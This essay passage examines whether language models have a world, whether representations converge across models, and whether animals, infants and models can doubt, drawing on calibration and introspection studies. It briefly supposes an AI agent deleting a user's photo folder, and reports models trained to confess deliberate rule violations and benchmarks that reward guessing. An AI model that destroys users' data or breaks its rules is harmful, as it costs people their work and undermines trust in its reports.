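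Part of the trend came from how similarity was measured. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) show that on some measures, networks with longer vectors look more alike even if their representations are unrelated. Researchers also tend to compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two networks with 24 layers each give 576 pairs of layers, and two with 48 layers each give 2,304, so larger networks have more chances of a lucky match. To correct for both problems, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the items so that each caption went with the wrong picture, and measured how high the scores went by chance.

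After this correction, measures that compare the whole arrangement of items mostly stopped rising with model size. Agreement survived on which items are neighbours, but not on how far apart they are. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, reply that applying the correction to the best match over many layers can itself remove a trend, so models may still be converging on a common overall arrangement. That question remains open, but the agreement about neighbours looks fairly secure.

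The cause of the agreement is less clear. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compares language models and finds that untrained ones are more alike than trained ones (0.864 against 0.612 on one measure of overall similarity). It attributes the similarity that remains after training to shared design and data. That would support Fazi, because models might then share a world with each other but not with us. But similar design can't explain why a caption and its own picture have matching neighbours, because shuffling the captions reduces the agreement to chance without changing either network.

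Ramidi and Scharp (2026), in *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis*, accept that models share a structure but doubt that it reveals reality as it is in itself, because all the data come from humans on Earth, who decide what to photograph and write about. The shared structure is still rich enough to help match pictures with words. They describe an experiment in which Schnaus and colleagues tried to pair kinds of picture with words using only the distances between pictures in a vision model and between words in a language model. With ten kinds of thing, the pairings were 100% correct at best. The method classified individual pictures correctly 51% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing.

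This partly answers the worry that the same structure could fit many different things, since a rich enough structure fits very few. But a structure can fit something without being about it. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that convergence alone doesn't determine the content of a representation. The catalogue of a photograph collection also matches the photographs, but it has no world. Still, the results favor Denson's view over Fazi's. Whether models agree because they all model one reality or because people selected the data, they model our world, though in the second case they model it as people present it.

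### Whether anything has to matter

A street atlas matches Manhattan better than any of the taxi networks, and it doesn't have a world either. One suggestion is that it lacks a world because nothing matters to it. The philosopher John Haugeland wrote in 1979 that the trouble with artificial intelligence is that computers don't give a damn. He thought that understanding a story often depends on a sense of what is at stake for the people in it, and that having this sense requires a life of one's own to care about.

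Haugeland was drawing on Heidegger's *Being and Time* (1927), which describes a hammer as something for driving in nails. The nails hold a house together, and the house shelters people. A world in Heidegger's sense is a network of such purposes that ends in what somebody is trying to do or be. A language model can describe every link in this network, but it doesn't need shelter. Hubert Dreyfus concluded that things would be significant to a machine as they are to us only if it had a body and needs much like ours. He may be right, but things also matter to dogs, whose bodies and needs differ from ours, so a machine might care about something in its own way.

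Denson suggests that "poor in world", Heidegger's phrase for animals, may be just right for machines. It doesn't seem quite right for a language model because, unlike Heidegger's bee, a model has no hunger or fear to absorb it and can talk about almost anything. A model is also under no pressure from an environment, but that does not make it free in Gadamer's sense, because it has nothing to set aside in the way an impartial juror sets aside her anger.

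Haugeland later gave a reason to think that caring is necessary even for getting things right. In "Truth and Rule-Following" (1998), he argues that we can think about objects only if we are committed to certain things being impossible. A chemist who finds that a sample has gained weight for no apparent reason checks the scales, repeats the measurement and, if the result persists, may give up part of her theory. On this view, a thinker is answerable to objects because she refuses to accept contradictions about them. The taxi networks, by contrast, could allow a turn after one route and forbid it after another, and nothing in them responded to the contradiction.

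This plausibly describes what scientists and other careful thinkers do, but it sets a high standard. The dog at the oak cares a great deal about the cat but probably not about consistency, and if Burge is right, its perception can still be accurate or inaccurate. Haugeland's condition is therefore more convincing as part of having a world in McDowell's sense, which includes being responsible for one's judgements, than as a condition for representing things at all.

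### Pictures, tools and consequences

In *The Meaning of Context and Co-text for Human Understanding and Large Language Models* (2025), Durt distinguishes a word's context, which includes the situation and what people are doing, from its co-text, which is only the surrounding text. Someone who reads that a shehnai is like an Indian oboe learns something because she already knows about music and instruments. Many current systems take in images and sound, but Durt thinks a model has only co-text even when its input is a video, because the video reaches it as a file of symbols.

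But the source of the symbols is what matters. The numbers in a photograph of Malcolm's yard depend on the light from the cat, while the words in a neighbour's report depend on what the neighbour noticed and remembered. If the neighbour names the wrong tree, the photograph can show the mistake. So pictures let a system check what people say against something besides other people's words. Durt is right that a stored photograph gives limited contact with the world, since somebody chose where to point the camera and the model can't look behind the tree. A system that can move its own camera no longer depends on other people to choose its view.

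Tools can put a language model in contact with the world without a camera. A search returns mostly more human writing, but running a program returns a result that perhaps nobody has written down. If a model makes up a software function while answering a question, the mistake may go unnoticed until a reader tries to use the function. A model working as an agent runs the code, gets an error message, looks up the right function and tries again, so the hallucination disrupts the model's own work before any person sees it.

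This seems to be the strongest reason to reject Fazi's view that such errors exist only for us.

Fazi could reply that the error message is just more tokens, and that the attempt failed only because a user wanted the program to work. The user does set the goal, but the code relied on a function that did not exist, regardless of what anyone wanted.

An agent's actions also have consequences in the world we live in. If it deletes the wrong folder, the user loses their photographs. When the user objects and the agent restores the folder, both have responded to the same thing and to each other, which is close to Davidson's triangle. Denson's case is stronger for such an agent than for a chatbot, because it no longer rests only on how we interpret the output. It is less clear that acting makes systems represent things more alike. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) notes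 that research on convergence has mostly studied vision and language, and hardly any of it has studied systems that predict the effects of actions.

None of this shows that anything matters to the agent. It may apologise for deleting the photographs, but the user has lost them. Persistence isn't good evidence of caring either, since developers train agents to keep going until a task is done. A better test of Haugeland's condition would be to see whether an agent tries to resolve a conflict between two of its own observations when nobody has asked it to and it could finish the task anyway.

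## Uncertainty and doubt in animals, infants and language models

An agent that noticed a conflict between two of its own observations might come to doubt one of them. But simpler abilities can look much like doubt from the outside, so it is easy to attribute doubt to a creature or a machine too soon.

Suppose again that Malcolm's dog stops barking at the oak and starts to sniff the ground. Four abilities could be involved. The dog may have a graded signal of uncertainty, an internal state that varies with the quality of its evidence. It may act on that signal by sniffing instead of jumping at the trunk. It may treat its belief that the cat is in the oak as possibly false. Only this third ability is doubt in the strict sense. And it may inquire and revise, which means looking for more evidence and changing its mind. Having one ability does not guarantee having the others. The dog could sniff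 its way to the maple without thinking it had been wrong, and the watcher at the window could doubt that the cat is in the oak without going to look.

The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce thought that doubt without any urge to inquire was hardly doubt at all. In "The Fixation of Belief" (1877), he describes belief as a settled habit that guides what we do, and doubt as an uneasy state that we struggle to escape. He calls this struggle inquiry, and says that putting a question mark after a sentence is not enough to start it. He was criticizing Descartes, who had set out to doubt everything he could. Nine years earlier, Peirce had written that we should not "pretend to doubt in philosophy what we do not doubt in our hearts".

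By Peirce's standard, a dog might really be in doubt although it can't say so, and a language model that writes "I'm not sure" might only be professing doubt. But a creature could feel uneasy and search without treating any belief as possibly false, which strict doubt requires. Davidson claims that only speakers have the idea of a false belief, and Bermúdez claims that examining a thought requires words. Both claims concern strict doubt, so evidence about the other three abilities cannot refute them by itself.

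### Animals that decline a test

In the 1990s, the psychologist J. David Smith and his colleagues gave a bottlenosed dolphin a hearing test. The dolphin pressed one paddle if it heard a tone of 2,100 hertz and another if the tone was lower. A third paddle let it skip the trial and get an easier one. It used this paddle mostly for tones just below 2,100 hertz, which it could hardly tell from the 2,100-hertz tone. On those trials it also slowed down and wavered as it swam towards the paddles. Rhesus monkeys behaved much the same way when judging whether a box on a screen contained 2,950 lit dots or fewer. People did too, and they said they skipped trials when they felt unsure.

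But the animals might simply have learned that certain tones and patterns seldom led to a reward. Robert Hampton ruled this out in 2001 with a test of memory. A monkey saw a picture on a screen, and then the picture disappeared. After a delay, the monkey could choose on two thirds of the trials whether to take a test in which it had to find the picture among four. On the rest, it had to take the test. It got a peanut for a right answer, nothing for a wrong one, and a less tasty pellet for declining the test. Because the monkey chose before the four pictures appeared, it could not judge from the screen how hard the test would be.

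The monkeys did better on tests they had chosen to take than on tests they were forced to take. *Are there Metacognitivists in the Fox Hole?*, a report on a related test with an Arctic fox, adds that the monkeys declined more often after long delays, when their memories were worse. According to a review, *Metacognition in nonhuman primates*, monkeys also tend to decline when the experimenter has shown them no picture to remember. *Rhesus monkeys metacognitively monitor memories of the order of events* reports similar results for the order in which pictures had appeared. Monkeys remembered the order of two pictures more easily when more pictures had come between them, and they declined the harder tests more often.

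Kornell, Son and Terrace had monkeys bet on answers they had already given. The monkeys saw six pictures, then had to find one of them among nine. Before learning whether they were right, they touched one of two symbols. The high-confidence symbol brought a large reward for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one, and the low-confidence symbol always brought a small reward. The monkeys chose the high-confidence symbol more often after right answers than after wrong ones.

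### Carruthers's explanation

These experiments show that animals without language have a graded signal of uncertainty and act on it. Many researchers go further and say that the monkeys know when they remember. The philosopher Peter Carruthers argued in 2008 that we can explain what the animals do without assuming that they think about their own minds.

On his account, an animal's beliefs and desires vary in strength, and those strengths are enough to explain its choices. Suppose a peanut is worth 10 units to one of Hampton's monkeys and a pellet is worth 5. If its memory of the picture gives it an 80% expectation of a peanut, taking the test is worth 8, so it takes the test. If the memory has faded and the expectation is 40%, the test is worth only 4, so the pellet is better. The monkey can choose correctly because its expectation is weak, without having the thought that it is weak.

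In later work with Williams, Carruthers adds a role for feelings. According to *Social cognition and metacognition in great apes*, they hold that animals monitor feelings such as uncertainty and effort, not their memories or beliefs as such. A monkey that dislikes feeling uncertain could learn that declining the test makes the feeling go away.

Hampton's design shows that the monkeys responded to something inside them, but an animal can respond to an internal state without having a thought about it, much as a phone dims its screen when its battery is low. The betting test comes closer to testing for doubt, because the monkey has already given its answer and the reward depends on whether that answer is right. But Carruthers can explain the bets too, since a monkey that only weakly expects the large reward will prefer the certain small one.

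Evidence from the brain slightly complicates Carruthers's account. In 2017, Miyamoto and colleagues temporarily shut down a small area at the front of monkeys' brains. The monkeys recognised pictures as well as before but placed worse bets on their answers. So a monkey's confidence depends on a further process that assesses the strength of its memory. Carruthers can reply that this process only turns the strength of a memory into a bet. He may be right, but a process that assesses memories, and can fail while memory itself still works, is at least part of what we would expect to find if monkeys monitor their memories.

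Carruthers's explanation would also fit the people in Smith's experiment, who skipped much the same trials as the monkeys. Our main reason for thinking that the people knew they were unsure is that they said so. If only speech can show that a creature is thinking about its own mind, then these tests could never show that an animal doubts, even if it does. The tests are compatible with the claim that doubt needs language, but they don't support it.

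### Children and apes that look for help

Goupil and colleagues (2016) tested 20-month-old infants, who could not yet talk about what they knew. An experimenter hid a toy in one of two boxes, and after 3 to 12 seconds the infant pointed to a box. On some trials, a curtain kept the infant from seeing where the toy went. Some of the infants had learned beforehand that they could get help by looking at their parent. These infants looked at their parent more often after longer delays and when they had not seen where the toy was hidden, and they made fewer mistakes than infants who could not ask for help.

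Toddlers also seek this kind of help in everyday life. *Growing Communicators*, a study of how toddlers communicate, reports that they tried to get information or help from a caregiver about five times an hour. So infants can inquire before they can put a question into words. Carruthers could say that the infants felt uneasy and turned to a parent, as they do when a stranger comes into the room. This would explain why they looked at the parent, but their behavior does not fit Peirce's idea of merely professed doubt, since they really were seeking an answer.

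Slightly older children can act on their ignorance better than they can report it. In *Young Children's Sensitivity to Their Own Ignorance in Informing Others*, Kim, Paulus and colleagues (2016) varied how much three- and four-year-olds knew about what was in a box. The children judged their own ignorance fairly accurately when deciding whether to tell somebody what was inside, but claimed to know more than they did when asked outright whether they knew. In *Uncertainty Monitoring by Young Children in a Computerized Task*, Beran, Decker and colleagues (2012) gave children a version of Smith's test, and the children asked for help most often with colours near the midpoint between pink and blue.

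The children's actions showed sensitivity to their own ignorance while they still misused the word "know", which suggests that this sensitivity doesn't come from the word. It doesn't show that they can doubt without language, because they did worse at saying "I don't know", which is closer to a thought about one's own mind than keeping quiet is.

Apes inquire too. In 2001, Josep Call and Malinda Carpenter hid food in one of several tubes. Chimpanzees, orangutans and two-year-old children often bent down to look inside before choosing, but did so less if they had seen where the food was hidden. *Social cognition and metacognition in great apes* argues that apes can work out that they are uncertain because they lack a piece of information, and can adjust their beliefs when they get new information. Apes also show something like Peirce's unease. *Chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) show subtle signs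 of uncertainty* (Allritz, McEwen and Call, 2021) reports that three chimpanzees' hands wavered more over harder choices on a touch screen, although the animals were very accurate throughout.

The best evidence that apes revise their beliefs comes from Schleihauf and colleagues, who reported in 2025 that chimpanzees switched boxes when better evidence favoured another. They also discounted a clue once they saw what was wrong with it, for example when they saw that a stone had made the rattle they had taken for food. This involves more than losing confidence, because the chimpanzee has to connect the stone with a sound it heard earlier. But it could do this by thinking only about the boxes, since if the stone made the noise, the noise is no reason to expect food. A person could reason the same way without thinking "I was wrong". Chimpanzees therefore seem to doubt by Peirce's standard, but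 it remains open whether they do by the strict one.

### Whether a model's confidence is any guide

A language model computes a probability for every possible next token, so it has a built-in graded signal. We need to know whether these probabilities vary with how likely the model is to be right. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days for which she gives a 70% chance of rain, and the same standard applies to a model's confidence.

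*Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) uses a case like the following to distinguish calibration from discrimination, the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. Suppose two models each answer ten questions and get six right. One gives 60% confidence for every answer. The other gives 80% for five answers, four of which are right, and 40% for the other five, two of which are right. Both are perfectly calibrated, but the first model's confidence is useless for deciding which answers to trust.

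One measure of discrimination is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer gets more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting a tie as half. The model with varied scores gets 17 out of 24, or about 0.71, and the model with constant scores gets 0.5, which is no better than chance. Yona and colleagues report that real models mostly score between 0.70 and 0.85 on factual questions. In their simulation, a model that scored 0.71 and got a quarter of its answers wrong had to withhold 52% of its right answers to reduce its error rate to 5%.

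Pretraining tends to produce calibration. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) explains that if a model could predict text better by making all its likelier outputs slightly more or less likely, training would already have pushed it to do so. The paper reprints OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, which show that the model was well calibrated after pretraining and less so after reinforcement learning, the later training that rewards some answers over others.

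A calibrated model can still make things up. Kalai and colleagues show that if a fifth of the birthdays in a pretrained model's training text appear only once, we should expect the model to get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong. A model can also be calibrated without representing any claim as possibly false. It can assign 60% to one answer and 40% to others without having a thought about that 60%, just as a monkey can have a weak expectation without noticing that it is weak.

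### Why models guess

Kalai and colleagues trace much of the overconfidence in later models to the way developers score them. Of ten popular tests they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know". Suppose a model is 60% confident of an answer, and a right answer earns one point. If wrong answers lose no points, guessing earns 0.6 points on average. If each wrong answer loses 3 points, the average is 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6.

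| Response | Average score if errors cost nothing | Average score if each error costs 3 points |
|---|---|---|
| Guess at 60% confidence | 0.6 | −0.6 |
| Guess at 90% confidence | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Say "I don't know" | 0 | 0 |

They propose telling the model in each question how confident it should be before it answers. If the threshold is *t*, each error should cost *t*/(1 − *t*) points, because guessing then pays only when the model's confidence is above *t*. A threshold of 75% gives a penalty of 3 points. (The paper prints 2 for this case, but its formula gives 3.)

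The proposal is sensible, but learning to abstain in this way would not by itself mean that a model had learned to doubt. The model would face the same choice as Hampton's monkeys, with points instead of peanuts as the reward, and Carruthers's explanation would fit it just as well. A low probability and training that rewarded abstaining would be enough to explain the behavior. If declining a test doesn't show that a monkey doubts, then saying "I don't know" doesn't show that a model does, even though the model uses words.

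### What a user believes

Doubting a claim requires some grasp of the difference between whether it is true and whether someone believes it. *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (Suzgun et al., 2025) tested 24 models on this difference with 13,000 questions. In one task, a user writes "I believe that" followed by a claim, then asks whether the user believes it. The answer is yes whether or not the claim is true, but when the claim was false, accuracy fell from 98.2% to 64.4% for OpenAI's GPT-4o and from over 90% to 14.4% for DeepSeek's R1.

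Nguyen and Salim (2026), in *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts*, tested ten open models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen 3.5 families and found that such errors are better explained by fact-checking than by an inability to separate belief from truth. In about 43% of the reasoning they sampled, the models checked whether the claim was true, though nobody had asked them to. When the claim was false, answers that followed such a check were right 25% of the time, compared with 76% for the rest. Telling the models not to check facts raised accuracy on false claims from 48% to 81%, averaged over phrases such as "I believe" and "I think".

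They also tried "I seriously doubt that". Models were now worse at acknowledging the user's attitude when the claim was true (54%) than when it was false (69%), which reversed the earlier pattern. In both cases, the models tended to correct the user instead of reporting what she had said about herself. Children who fail the false-belief task make a similar mistake.

One sentence of instruction fixed much of the problem, so these models could usually distinguish a person's belief or doubt from the facts when they were answering the right question. This is some evidence that a system can learn the concept of doubt largely from text. But in these tests the user had stated the doubts in words, and a model could report them perfectly without ever doubting anything itself.

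### Whether models notice their own states

Models also describe their own internal states, but these descriptions are hard to assess because models learned to talk this way from people. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), Jack Lindsey of Anthropic tested such descriptions by changing a model's internal states. He recorded the model's activations when it was about to discuss a word, such as "bread", and subtracted its average activations for other words. He then told the model that researchers might inject a thought into it, added the difference to its activations on some trials, and asked whether it noticed anything.

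Lindsey tested nine Claude models. The newest, Opus 4.1, detected the injected concept and named it on about 20% of trials when he chose the best layer and injection strength. Like the other publicly released versions, it never reported an injection in 100 trials without one. It also reported the injection before it had written anything about the concept, so it was not inferring its state from its own text.

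Another of Lindsey's experiments comes closer to doubt. He made it look as though the model had replied "bread" for no reason, then asked whether it had meant to. The model normally said the word was an accident. If he had injected "bread" into its activations before the word appeared, it often accepted the word as its own and made up a reason for it. So when these models disowned a reply, they were relying partly on what they had been about to say, a simple check of an output against an earlier state.

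Later work suggests that the models notice less than they seem to. In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) repeated the injections with 821 concepts in two large open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. At the best layers, the models reported an injection on 54% and 32% of coherent trials, but never named the right concept on more than 14%. When Qwen named a wrong concept, it said "apple" 75% of the time. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models can tell *that* something is unusual, but not *what* it is. Even this conclusion needs some caution, because with one of the best settings, Qwen also said 29% of the time that it felt as though it had hands.

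Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, added trials without any injection, in which the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with some concept. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B often reported these concepts as injected thoughts. Even when the researchers offered "textual manipulation" as an answer, the models could not reliably tell the two apart. Singh and colleagues compare the debate with the one about monkeys, and think that the models' reports could come from a general sensitivity to anything odd. They point out that a simple program could accurately print "my activations were altered" whenever some number got too high, and nobody would say that the program was thinking about itself.

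Models can be trained to do much better. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) cites work by Rivera and Africa in which light additional training let models detect up to 95.5% of injections and name 71.2% of concepts they had not been trained on. But such training may give a model a special detector for injections, in which case the results would be little evidence about whether it can examine its ordinary states. Claude models newer than those Lindsey tested might also do better without this extra training. Higher scores would still not answer Carruthers's question, which is about how a creature produces its response, not how often the response is right.

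These experiments put language models in much the same position as Hampton's monkeys. Both respond to something internal, but we don't know whether either represents its own state as such. The models' command of language has, if anything, made this harder to find out, because models, unlike monkeys, can make up stories, as with the apple.

### Words of doubt and states of uncertainty

Unlike the dog, language models can put doubt into words, but their words are an unreliable guide to whether any state of doubt lies behind them. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) cites evidence that the confidence models state may imitate how people write rather than reflect the models' own uncertainty.

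Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested 13 models on 11 sets of questions and let each model use hedges in its own way. To estimate a model's confidence in a sentence, they had it answer the same question several more times and counted the answers that did not contradict the sentence. They then averaged the results for each phrase, such as "I think" or "it is likely". A model that consistently used "perhaps" only when it was nearly certain would pass the test.

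The confidence that went with each phrase was fairly stable within one kind of question but less so across kinds. On a scale from 0 to 1, a phrase's average predicted GPT-5's confidence to within 0.11 on average for similar questions, but only to within 0.26 for questions of another kind. For Gemini 3.1 Pro the errors were 0.08 and 0.12, but its average confidence differed so little from phrase to phrase that it was easy to predict. Models ranked the phrases in a fairly consistent order, though whether a model hedged at all seemed to matter more than which hedge it chose. For many models, the order was consistent largely because sentences without any hedge stood apart. When Liu and Cohan left those sentences out, Qwen3-32B's consistency score fell from 0.88 to 0.27.

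The opposite mismatch also occurs. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday, and to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different wrong dates, which suggests that it was uncertain, but its answers expressed no doubt. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) found that a Qwen model with 32 billion weights denied that anyone had injected a concept, although its middle layers showed signs of detecting one. When the researchers gave it a document arguing that AI systems can introspect, the share of injections it reported rose from 0.3% to 39.9%, while false alarms rose by only 0.6 percentage points.

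*Internal Knowledge Without External Expression* (2026) describes a model trained from scratch on classical Chinese, with none of the later training that chatbots get. Its internal signal of uncertainty grew stronger throughout training, but it never expressed uncertainty in words. One small model does not prove a general rule, but the result suggests that learning to predict language can give a system a graded signal of uncertainty without training it to express that signal in words. So models have the words that the dog lacks, and they also have a state of uncertainty, but the two are only loosely connected.

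Peirce would ask whether a model's words of doubt lead to inquiry. Huang and colleagues reported in 2023 that models often did worse after being asked to review their own reasoning with no hint about whether it was right. Reasoning models can do better when there are steps to check. In an example from Kalai and colleagues, DeepSeek-V3 was asked ten times how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK" and answered 2 or 3, while the reasoning model R1 spelled the word out and correctly found one. But Yona and colleagues cite evidence that longer reasoning often makes models invent more facts and abstain less. Spelling out a word gives a model something new to check, which it doesn't get from thinking longer about a birthday it can't recall.

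Yona and colleagues also discuss an attempt to train models to confess their errors. The models learned to admit deliberate violations of their rules but not hallucinations. This makes sense if a model often has no internal sign that a particular answer is false. A person who is sincerely wrong also lacks such a sign, so the result does not show that models lack an ability to doubt that humans have.

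Ken Tsui reported in 2025 that models often failed to correct an error in their own output, although they corrected the same error when a user had made it. Adding the word "Wait" after the error made them correct far more of their own errors. A model takes its own text as input, so a word of doubt can change what it computes next, even if nothing in the model prompted the word. Peirce thought that professing doubt could not start an inquiry in people, but in this case it starts one in a model.

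An agent with tools can look for information beyond its own text. Yona and colleagues think uncertainty should determine when an agent searches and how far it trusts what it finds. They report that current search agents often search when they don't need to. If an agent looks up what it already knows as readily as what it doesn't, its inquiry isn't prompted by doubt.
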